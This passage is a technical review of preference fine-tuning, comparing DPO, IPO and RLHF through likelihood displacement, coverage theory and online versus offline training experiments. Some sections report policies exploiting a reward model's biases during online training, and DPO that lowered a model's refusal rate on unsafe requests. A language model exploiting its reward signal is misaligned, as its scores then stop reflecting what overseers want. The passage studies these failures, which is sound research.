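| B | 0.493 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.002 | 0.848 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.0015 | 0.00002 | 0.9985 | 0.68 |

Policy C gives the preferred response half its original probability, and policy D gives it one two-hundredth. The loss still falls because the rejected response's probability shrinks by a larger factor. The KL figures assume that the other responses keep their relative proportions. If policy D instead put all 0.9985 of their combined probability on one response with a reference probability of 0.0001, its KL divergence would be about 9 nats, but its DPO loss would still be 0.517.

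More comparisons narrow the choice of policy, but only among the responses they include. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give an example with three possible responses, only two of which are compared. Infinitely many policies then minimise a loss that, like DPO's, depends only on h. They prove that the optimum is unique if the comparisons cover every response the reference model can produce, but no dataset of text can cover them all.

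### The gradient, term by term

The loss doesn't determine where the probability goes, so the answer has to come from the training process. Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

gradient = −β · σ(−β·h) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

The weight σ(−β·h) is the probability, according to the implicit reward, that the label would have been reversed. It starts at 0.5 for every pair. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.27 when h reaches 10 nats, and it drops to 0.01 only at about 46 nats. A small β therefore weakens the gradient from each pair but lets it keep increasing h for longer.

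The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight. Because the weight is always positive, the reference model can shrink a pair's update but can't reverse it, whereas RLHF's penalty pulls the policy back when it has drifted too far for the reward it gained.

The bracket raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same coefficient. In a lookup table with one adjustable score per response, this would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others alone, so the preferred response would always become more likely. Such a table would end up at policy A. A preferred response can lose probability only because a real network uses the same weights for many responses, so lowering one response's score also changes the scores of others.

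### How a preferred response loses probability

At each position, a language model turns the preceding text into a hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and its inner product with the hidden vector is the token's score. A softmax converts these scores into probabilities. When both responses are single tokens, the DPO gradient moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The tokens whose vectors point furthest in that direction gain the most, and the preferred token may not be among them.

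For example, suppose each token's vector is a single number that measures agreement, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". An annotator prefers "No" to "Never". Subtracting the number for "Never" from the number for "No" gives +1, so training moves the hidden value towards agreement. If the starting probabilities are 0.10 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.05 for "Never", a move of 2 units changes them to 0.86, 0.13 and 0.001. "No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen, but the model mostly answers "Yes". Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which pushes up the preferred token's probability, as in the lookup table. Whether "No" becomes more or less likely depends on which effect is larger.

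Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". To show that it happens even in a simple setting, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Both responses were one token long. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

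| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
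| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The largest drop in the table is harmless because Llama switched to the same word, capitalized differently or with a leading space. The reversals of meaning came from pairs whose two tokens meant nearly the same thing.

Probabilities can fall even without the causes that earlier papers proposed, which were limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, and the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. The experiment used one prompt and one token, and Razin and colleagues got similar results from base models without the supervised stage.

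### Pushing down a response in longer text

Two long responses usually diverge after a few tokens. After that, each token follows different text in the two responses, so training no longer raises and lowers probabilities within the same prediction. In the rejected response, it lowers the probability of each token without specifying which token should replace it.

With a softmax, a gradient step that lowers one token's log probability raises the score of each other token in proportion to its current probability, so the scores of likely tokens rise most. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one large step (of size 2) that pushes down the last token changes the probabilities to 0.78, 0.21 and 0.006. The middle token was not pushed down, but it loses nearly a third of its probability because the first token's score rises more.

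Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They tracked step by step how training on one response changes a model's probabilities for others. They used the effect to explain why running DPO for too long on responses the model didn't generate makes even the desired outputs less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links the effect to models that keep repeating simple phrases.

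Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced squeezing in a three-class classifier. They trained it on class 0 for ten passes, to imitate supervised fine-tuning, and then trained it to lower the probability of class 1. Class 2 lost probability too, and only class 0 gained. Their remedy calculates each gradient at slightly shifted output-layer weights, which changes how fast the probabilities move. With GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the probability of preferred responses and stopped the model's most likely response from gaining probability. This suggests that the optimiser can change which responses gain probability even when the loss function is the same.

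The toy model in *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows probability moving to responses outside the data. It is a small network trained with four prompts and ten responses, of which four appeared as preferred, four appeared as rejected, and two never appeared. For each prompt, the network initially gave each of the eight responses in the data a probability of 0.12 and each of the other two 0.02. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it along with the rejected ones, while the two unseen responses gained.

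Yan and colleagues attribute this to a gradient on the rejected response that grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. The gradient with respect to the probability does grow this way, but changing a softmax network's weights moves a probability in proportion to its current size, which cancels the growth. The gradients with respect to the two responses' log probabilities are always equal in size and never exceed β. Shared weights better explain the later decline, since the preferred responses would have kept gaining probability in a lookup table, which has no shared weights.

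They also varied the starting probabilities, using 0.12 for responses the model would produce itself and 0.02 for those it rarely would. The decline was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12, with the best response peaking at about 0.6. This result is one argument for using on-policy data.

### Which pairs cause harm

Razin and colleagues turned their theory into a score that predicts which preference pairs will cause displacement. Let S_w be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

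CHES = S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w

The score's first term approximates how much lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one, and its second approximates how much the preferred response gains from being trained upward. A higher score therefore predicts more displacement.

"Unintentional Unalignment" tested its CHES score by training Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on separate groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen at five points between the lowest and highest scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in groups with low scores. DPO therefore doesn't always make preferred responses less likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the responses and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, didn't predict the loss.

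Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response. Hidden vectors from different responses mostly point in similar directions, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to S_w · S_l. Length therefore influences DPO somewhat, even if annotators don't care about length.

The most serious result came from training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had another model label each one as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above other responses and used a reward model to rank pairs with matching labels. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs compared two refusals. DPO was meant to increase refusals, but it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on new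 prompts.

These responses came from the models themselves, so sampling the data on-policy before training was not enough to prevent the problem. Two changes did prevent it:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rate dropped again.
- Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response stopped the drop, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

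Human-labeled pairs of responses from a varied set of other models also caused no displacement. So a clear difference between the two responses matters more than whether the model being trained wrote them.

The evidence that displacement causes harm is weaker for ordinary chat training. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that the displaced probability usually goes to responses that are about as good. Lambert writes that the practical impact of displacement is not well known, but lists it as a possible reason online methods can do better than DPO.

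### Infinite margins and the IPO remedy

With one label per pair, as in many datasets, the loss also sets no limit on h. β sets DPO's KL distance from the reference model only in the ideal solution, although Lambert describes it as doing so explicitly. Azar and colleagues show that when one response always wins, Bradley–Terry can give it a 100% chance of winning only if the reward gap is infinite. The tilted distribution then gives the losing response zero probability for every value of β.

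A small group of annotators will often agree unanimously, even though people in general rarely do. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and with only one annotator, the data can't contain any disagreement.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three responses, a, b and c, and three labels: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained a lookup-table policy for 18,000 steps. For every β they tried, DPO put almost all the probability on a. DPO also pushes a response's probability towards zero if the response lost its only comparison, and such responses are likely to be common when a dataset contains few comparisons per response.

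A language model's margins stay finite because training ends and because the model responds similarly to similar pairs, so conflicting labels on them partly cancel out. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and the KL penalty effective.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses this problem by replacing the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability of winning a comparison. The objective becomes the policy's average chance of beating a response from the comparison data, minus β times the KL divergence. If those responses come from the reference model, this is the win-rate objective that best-of-N nearly optimises. Since a probability can't exceed 1, fitting a label never requires an infinite margin.

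Each pair enters the IPO calculation in both orders. In one order the target for h is 1/β, and in the other it is 0. Averaging them gives the loss

(h − 1/(2β))²

DPO's gradient on a labelled pair always pushes h up, but IPO's pushes it back down once h passes 1/(2β). The next table shows the best h under each loss for a single pair with β = 0.1, depending on how many annotators choose the same response.

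| Share choosing the same response | DPO (nats) | IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one is always preferred to the other. The ideal IPO policy chooses the preferred response 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, while the ideal DPO policy chooses it every time at either value.

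IPO's loss also depends only on h, so it fixes the size of the margin but not where the probability goes. Policies A to D from the start of this section would all have the same IPO loss. Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO too. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems, so their experiments confirm the argument about margins but don't show that IPO trains better language models.

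### Does the equivalence depend on the reference model?

A recent paper claims a more basic flaw in DPO. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods share an objective only if the optimal RLHF policy already makes every preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Write d for log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)), which is positive when a policy favours the preferred response, and Δr for the true reward gap. The tilted distribution has

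d = d_ref + Δr/β

where d_ref is the reference model's value. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, d can be negative even at the RLHF optimum. For example, suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, so that d_ref is −6.9. With Δr = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the optimum is d = −1.9, and the rejected response is still 6.7 times as likely. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such a case.

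This is easy to check when the labels follow Bradley–Terry. A share p = σ(Δr) of labels then favours the better response and the rest favour the other, so the expected DPO loss is

−p · log σ(β·h) − (1 − p) · log σ(−β·h)

The expected loss is lowest when σ(β·h) = p, which means h = Δr/β. Since h is d − d_ref, this is the RLHF optimum, whichever response the reference model ranks higher. In the example, p is 0.62 and the expected loss is 0.663 at the RLHF optimum. It rises to 0.667 for a policy that makes the two responses equally likely, and to 0.715 for one with d = 5. The policy that minimizes the expected DPO loss is therefore the RLHF optimum, even though it makes the rejected response more likely than the chosen one.

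The error is in the half of the proof meant to show that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, move some probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, and calculate that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the labels that favour the preferred response. On the remaining share of labels, 1 − p, the loss rises by enough to more than cancel that fall.

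Their calculation also doesn't depend on the condition failing. It would work for any other pair, so it would prove that DPO and RLHF never agree, which contradicts the other half of their theorem. In that half, and in their analysis of a second variant of their method, they use the full Bradley–Terry probabilities. Azar and colleagues had already proved the equivalence without assuming anything about how the reference model ranks responses. Their proof requires only that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are finite, and it holds even if people's preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry.

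If each pair has one label, the calculation is correct but reduces to the infinite-margin argument. DPO's best margin is infinite for every pair, including pairs where the reference model agrees with the annotator.

Yang and colleagues are right that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, so its loss can be low while the policy still favours rejected responses. They acknowledge that the RLHF optimum can also favour rejected responses. They are also right that the gradient fades before the policy overcomes a strong initial preference for a rejected response. With β = 0.1 and d_ref = −47, a pair's weight in the gradient is below 1% by the time the policy makes both responses equally likely.

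They report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This rate is weak evidence of how badly aligned the model is. The standard deviation of d_ref was 46.7 nats, much of which probably reflects length, because a long response usually has a far lower probability than a short one. The average of Δr/β was only 0.20 nats, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, people would choose the better response in a pair with that gap 50.5% of the time. The reward model's scores were therefore probably on too small a scale for this test, and multiplying them by a constant would change the violation rate.

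### The constrained variant

Yang and colleagues' alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss:

−log σ( β·h − γ · (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The margin keeps the gradient strong for longer, especially on responses that the reference model rarely produces. With a large enough γ, the optimal policy makes every preferred response more likely than the rejected one. This target differs from RLHF's and isn't obviously better. There are many good ways to write a long answer, so a sensible policy may give each a lower probability than a short, mediocre reply.

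The formula is also hard to apply literally to whole responses. If a response has a log probability of −100 under the reference model, 1/π_ref is about 10⁴³. Unless the code rescales these probabilities, the gradient weight would stay at 1 for almost every pair, and the loss would never stop pushing the two responses in each pair apart.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback prompts with labels from the reward model ArmoRM. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which uses more difficult prompts, CPO's win rate was 32.6% and DPO's was 28.9%, with a small gap between their 90% confidence intervals. CPO's lead over SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, was within the margin of error.

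CPO had a much larger advantage when the reference model was bad. Yang and colleagues trained the model to imitate rejected responses on part of the data, then applied each method to that model using the rest. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Yang and colleagues used a different judge for the main results, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

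| Share of data used to spoil the model | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO is evidently better at escaping a bad starting point. That doesn't show that DPO and RLHF have different objectives, because a KL penalty would also hold an RLHF policy close to the spoiled model, and Yang and colleagues did not run RLHF for comparison. They also tested a simpler fix, replacing negative values of d_ref with zero in the DPO loss. With the original model as the reference and GPT-4.1 as the judge, this fix reached 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO, so CPO's benefit doesn't come merely from ignoring the reference model's wrong rankings.

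## Fixed data and fresh samples

Standard DPO trains offline, on responses fixed in advance, while RLHF trains online, on fresh samples from the current policy. Fresh samples add no new information about what people prefer, because the reward model that scores them was trained on the same existing labels.

Fresh samples help catch unintended behavior that arises during training. Suppose training has made the policy answer 1% of prompts in a way that appears nowhere in the preference data. A batch of 500 fresh samples will contain at least one such answer 99% of the time, and if the reward model scores it low, the next update makes it rarer. DPO can't correct the problem directly, because its batches never include that kind of answer.

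### What the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states this difference as a theorem about coverage, which limits how much more likely a trained policy can make any response than the reference model does. The paper assumes that the responses in the preference pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage means that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most some constant C for every possible policy π. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

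Suppose both methods learn rewards with average squared error ε on the reference model's responses. DPO then falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to C·√ε, where C is the global constant. The bound for RLHF replaces C with the local constant, which is never larger and can be far smaller. If global coverage fails, a policy can meet DPO's accuracy condition and still have an infinite KL divergence.

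Global coverage is very demanding because it must hold for every possible policy, including one that puts all its probability on the reference model's rarest response. C must therefore be at least one over that response's probability, and for text this is an astronomically large number. Local coverage is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores are bounded. If they lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β.

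For example, suppose a reference model answers a question with a short explanation half the time and a long one the other half. Once in a billion answers it uses the wrong language, and no preference pair includes such an answer. The rewards are 0.1 for the long explanation and 0 for the short one, and β is 0.1. The tilted distribution gives the long explanation 73% and the short one 27%, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the reference model.

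A policy whose implicit rewards for both explanations are 0.1 lower than at this optimum has the same gap between them, and therefore the same DPO loss. But both explanations have lost 63% of their probability. All of that lost probability can go to answers in the wrong language, which makes the KL divergence 12.5 nats. For RLHF's optimum to match this policy, the reward model would have to give wrong-language answers a score of about 2.2, which is 22 times the gap between the two explanations. If it mistakenly gave them a score of 1, the optimal policy would still use the wrong language only about once in 84,000 answers.

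The theorem shows that DPO's loss permits such a policy, but not that gradient descent would find it. Local coverage is also a weaker protection than it sounds, because a bound on KL divergence limits only average drift. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, even that bound is 20 nats.

Networks can also generalise correctly to responses outside the data. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and a reward linear in those features. The preference pairs covered 50 of the responses, but not the best one. Likelihood displacement was useful in this case, because both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more likely while the preferred responses in the data became less likely.

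Best-of-N and quantilization also score fresh samples, but only from the unchanged reference model, so their coverage constants are their probability caps, N and 1/q. If the preference pairs also came from the reference model, the reward model scores only the kind of text it was trained on. But the samples these methods choose from never improve.

### Fresh samples without scores

RLHF samples new responses during training, and it uses them both to get new scores and to measure drift from the reference model. Song and colleagues separated these two uses with HyPO, which trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples that nobody labels or scores. They compared HyPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

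| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The KL penalty reduced drift by 29–40% and raised the win rate by four to six points. HyPO also drifted less than DPO when both trained for five passes through the data. But HyPO's win rate was lower than PPO's in a similar experiment, so the missing KL penalty explains only part of DPO's disadvantage against PPO there.

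### A controlled comparison at equal drift

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful test of online against offline training. It used the same loss, IPO, for both. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, in place of human raters, relabelled the pairs in four datasets: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

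The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method used those pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled pairs of fresh responses from the current policy. The policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with different learning rates, values of β and training lengths, but used a single setting for the online method, so any advantage from tuning went to the offline method.

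They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither method gained an advantage just by moving further. They measured performance as the win rate against a strong fixed policy, with the 11B model as the judge. Both methods improved at first and then got worse as KL divergence grew. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their peak win rates were higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two.

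Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it sees a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from the online run, with its label, and trained offline on the saved data. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, but using them in random order was little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. The responses and labels were the same in both cases, so the timing must have mattered. Each batch has to resemble the policy's current responses, though not exactly, since light shuffling did no harm.

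This result is compatible with Song and colleagues' theorem. The saved data cover the policies that the online run passed through, but training on the same data in a different order can produce a policy they don't cover. Global coverage would also require data for that policy.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the offline responses were too poor. They generated new pairs with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the 11B model label them. Offline training on these pairs only slightly improved the starting model, probably because comparing two excellent answers reveals little about the starting model's mistakes. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs from two later policies, even when those policies differed a lot in quality.

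Tang and colleagues also tested whether online policies win because they are better at telling good responses from bad ones. A policy can classify a pair by picking the response with the higher implicit reward. On the relabelled pairs, the offline policies were right 60–70% of the time and the online policies slightly less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

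A policy can rank pairs correctly despite likelihood displacement, which makes these results less surprising. Training lowered the probability of the dataset's preferred responses under every policy, and lowered it most under the offline ones. The pairs an online policy learns from change as it does, so it only has to shift probability towards the better of its current answers.

The separate preference model classified pairs more accurately than any of the policies did, which may explain some of the online advantage. This higher accuracy can't explain the shuffling result, because the shuffled pairs had the same labels from the same model.

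When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the better of two responses, the online version still did better than the offline one except on the Chatbot Arena data, but shuffled data worked about as well as fresh data. The timing of samples therefore seems to matter mainly for losses that also lower the probability of some responses. A good answer is worth imitating whenever it was sampled, but lowering the probability of an answer that the policy no longer gives has little direct benefit and can move probability in unpredictable ways.

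The gap between online and offline training shrank slowly as policies grew to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, but it didn't close. The gap between fresh and shuffled data shrank faster on two of the three datasets in this test, so timing may matter less for large models. All the models were from the older T5 family, and Tang and colleagues didn't test PPO.

### When good responses are rare

Fresh samples matter most when the reference model rarely produces the responses people want. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial rewards based on length so they could measure the true reward exactly. They trained with PPO and used 64 responses for each update, but generated between 64 and 256 at a time. When they generated 256, the last update on each batch used responses from a policy three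 updates old.

| Task | Where the best responses lie | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Far shorter than the model usually writes | Faster learning and higher true reward |
| Skew Length | Also far shorter, and most preference data are short too | The same, with larger differences |
| Mode Length | Close to the usual length | Almost none |

Two simpler on-policy algorithms showed the same pattern. They also got higher rewards with fresher samples on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, where a reward model scored responses in place of people. Tajwar and colleagues expect ordinary chat training to resemble Min Length more than Mode Length, because people tend to prefer longer responses than a reference model usually writes.

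Some reuse of old samples is acceptable. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, probably because its clipping excludes samples that no longer match the policy. Supervised training on the best of several samples improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many more.

### Online and iterative DPO

DPO can also train on fresh samples. In online DPO, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a reward model or another judge picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the new pair. Iterative DPO does the same in larger batches. These methods keep DPO's loss but change where the pairs come from, so they test fairly directly whether fixed data cause DPO's problems.

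In Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks, online DPO learned faster than offline DPO and reached a better result when good responses were rare. It also beat PPO in that case. When good responses were common, all the methods did about equally well. Fresh samples therefore seem to help by finding better responses, and pushing down rejected responses seems to help by moving probability to the better ones quickly. But these tasks are easy for a reward model, which can learn to measure length almost perfectly.

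Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, attribute the advantage to changes in coverage during training. If a policy gives a good kind of answer 1% of the time, 100 samples contain about one. Once an update raises this to 10%, the next 100 samples contain about ten, so each batch is more informative than the last. They prove that online DPO can reduce its error to ε using a number of comparisons proportional to C·log(1/ε), where C measures coverage. In the worst case, any method limited to samples from the starting model needs at least about C/ε² comparisons. At ε = 0.01, leaving out constants, that is more than 2,000 times as many.

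The proof assumes that the policy has a simple linear form and that every new pair gets a fresh label from the true preferences. Online DPO with a frozen reward model doesn't meet the second assumption, because the reward model repeats the same errors however many samples it labels. In experiments, though, Kim and colleagues found that online DPO beat the offline version and kept improving from round to round. They also proved that a well-chosen mixture of responses can reach the target in two rounds, so the policy doesn't need fresh samples at every step.

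The results of training on fresh samples also depend heavily on the reward model that scores them. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, compares offline and online DPO directly. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. *CroCo* attributes online DPO's results to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit an external reward model's biases. Its method trains on the model's own generations, so the offline data were probably already close to on-policy, which would leave less for fresh samples to add.

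*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) questions whether fresh samples are the main reason iterative DPO does better. Iterative DPO also adds a separate preference model, and controlled experiments suggested that this model is a key factor. Zhang therefore proposes training a preference model first, then transferring its estimated preference probabilities to the policy offline. The finding fits the argument that judging responses is easier than generating them. It is harder to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' result that shuffled data labeled by a separate model did little to improve offline training with IPO.

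### A newer comparison on human labels

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo et al., 2026) compared DPO with RLHF on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 human comparisons between chatbot responses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method at several values of β, using GRPO for RLHF, and had GPT-5.2 compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's.

As DPO's policies drifted further, measured by KL divergence, their accuracy on held-out preference pairs kept rising, but their win rate peaked and then fell. GRPO's reward-model score and win rate rose together over the whole range of drift that He and colleagues tested. At equally low KL divergence, however, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO.

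DPO's accuracy rose while its win rate fell, which agrees with what Tang and colleagues found. GRPO's steady improvement is also consistent with their results. Their online policies eventually got worse, but the GRPO runs may not have gone far enough for this to happen. The results do conflict at low KL divergence, where Tang and colleagues generally found online training better. Different prompts are an unlikely explanation, because their helpfulness and harmlessness data come from the same collection as HH-RLHF.

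The two studies differ in several other ways:

- Tang and colleagues used one loss for both methods. He and colleagues changed the loss and the source of the samples together, so their result can't isolate the effect of fresh samples.
- In the earlier study, one model labelled all the data and judged the results. Its labels were consistent, so a smaller preference model could learn them well. He and colleagues used the original human labels and a different judge, which leaves more room for reward-model errors.
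- Qwen2.5-7B is a much stronger model than a 770-million-parameter T5, and the earlier study found smaller gaps with larger policies.

He and colleagues also ran DPO, IPO and SimPO both offline and online, which gives a closer comparison. The online versions used a reward model to label fresh pairs. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, offline | HH-RLHF, online | UltraFeedback, offline | UltraFeedback, online |
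|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 68.9% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 83.4% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| SimPO | 83.0% | 81.2% | 71.9% | 73.8% |

Offline training did slightly better with all three losses on HH-RLHF, which people labeled. Online training did better with two of the three on UltraFeedback, which an AI model labeled. Tang and colleagues' labels also came from a model. Fresh samples may therefore help more when the labels are consistent enough for a reward model to learn them well. The evidence is weak, because the UltraFeedback results have standard errors of about 1.5 points and the HH-RLHF results vary by up to 1.8 points between runs.

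Online policies again classified human preferences poorly. At high KL divergence, their accuracy on held-out pairs fell below 50%, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the policies were exploiting the reward model. That may be true, but low accuracy alone is weak evidence for it, since Tang and colleagues also found low accuracy in online policies that wrote better responses than the offline ones.

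He et al. also checked how well the implicit reward ranks a policy's own fresh responses. Its agreement with GPT-5.2 fell from 60.3% a fifth of the way through training to 54.6% at the end, which is not much better than chance.

The paper's method, Ultra-DPO, uses this weak signal anyway. It keeps the DPO loss on human labels and adds a small reinforcement learning term that scores fresh responses by their implicit reward. This raised the win rate on HH-RLHF to 87.8% without a separate reward model. In the version that worked best, the extra term effectively rewards moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence was 46.8 nats, compared with 16.9 for a DPO run in the same setup.

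HyPO uses fresh samples for the opposite purpose, to penalise drift, and it also beat DPO. Both approaches probably helped because DPO had drifted too far in the HyPO experiments, where it moved 45 to 69 nats on summaries of at most 53 tokens, and apparently not far enough on HH-RLHF. Moving further on HH-RLHF was still risky. When He and colleagues raised the weight of the extra term from 0.03 to 0.10, the win rate reached 83.1% and then fell to 2.2% by the end of training.

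## What a separate reward model adds

Training a policy on fresh samples labeled by a reward model often works better than fitting it directly to the preference labels, as offline DPO does, even though the reward model learns from the same preference pairs. This is surprising because, by the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about the dataset's source than the dataset itself does. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why it happens.

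They first proved that training a separate reward model makes no difference if both methods optimise exactly and the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policy network can represent implicitly. This holds even with few labels and poor coverage, because RLHF and DPO then fit the same functions to the same data. With a KL penalty, the proof also requires the network to be able to represent the policy that fits the data best.

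### A reward model trained on the same labels

The experiments used Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. Each reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human labels. Every policy was trained with the DPO loss. For the online runs, the team sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and paired the highest with the lowest. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

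| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat one pass of offline DPO by about six points with the same number of gradient steps. The reward model could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same labels.

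The online runs sampled only once, before training, so constantly refreshed data can't explain the gain. But other differences may affect the comparison. The best and worst of 25 summaries probably differ more in quality than a typical human-labelled pair. The online runs also sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and multiplied the model's logits by ten to match, which can change how strongly a given β restrains the policy.

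### The rival explanations

DPO's missing KL penalty can't explain the gap in these experiments, because the online and offline runs used the same loss. Swamy and colleagues accept that it contributes to the gap in other settings.

Another possibility is that extra examples make the optimum easier to find even if they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier when its solution is already determined. If so, more samples labelled by the reward model should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

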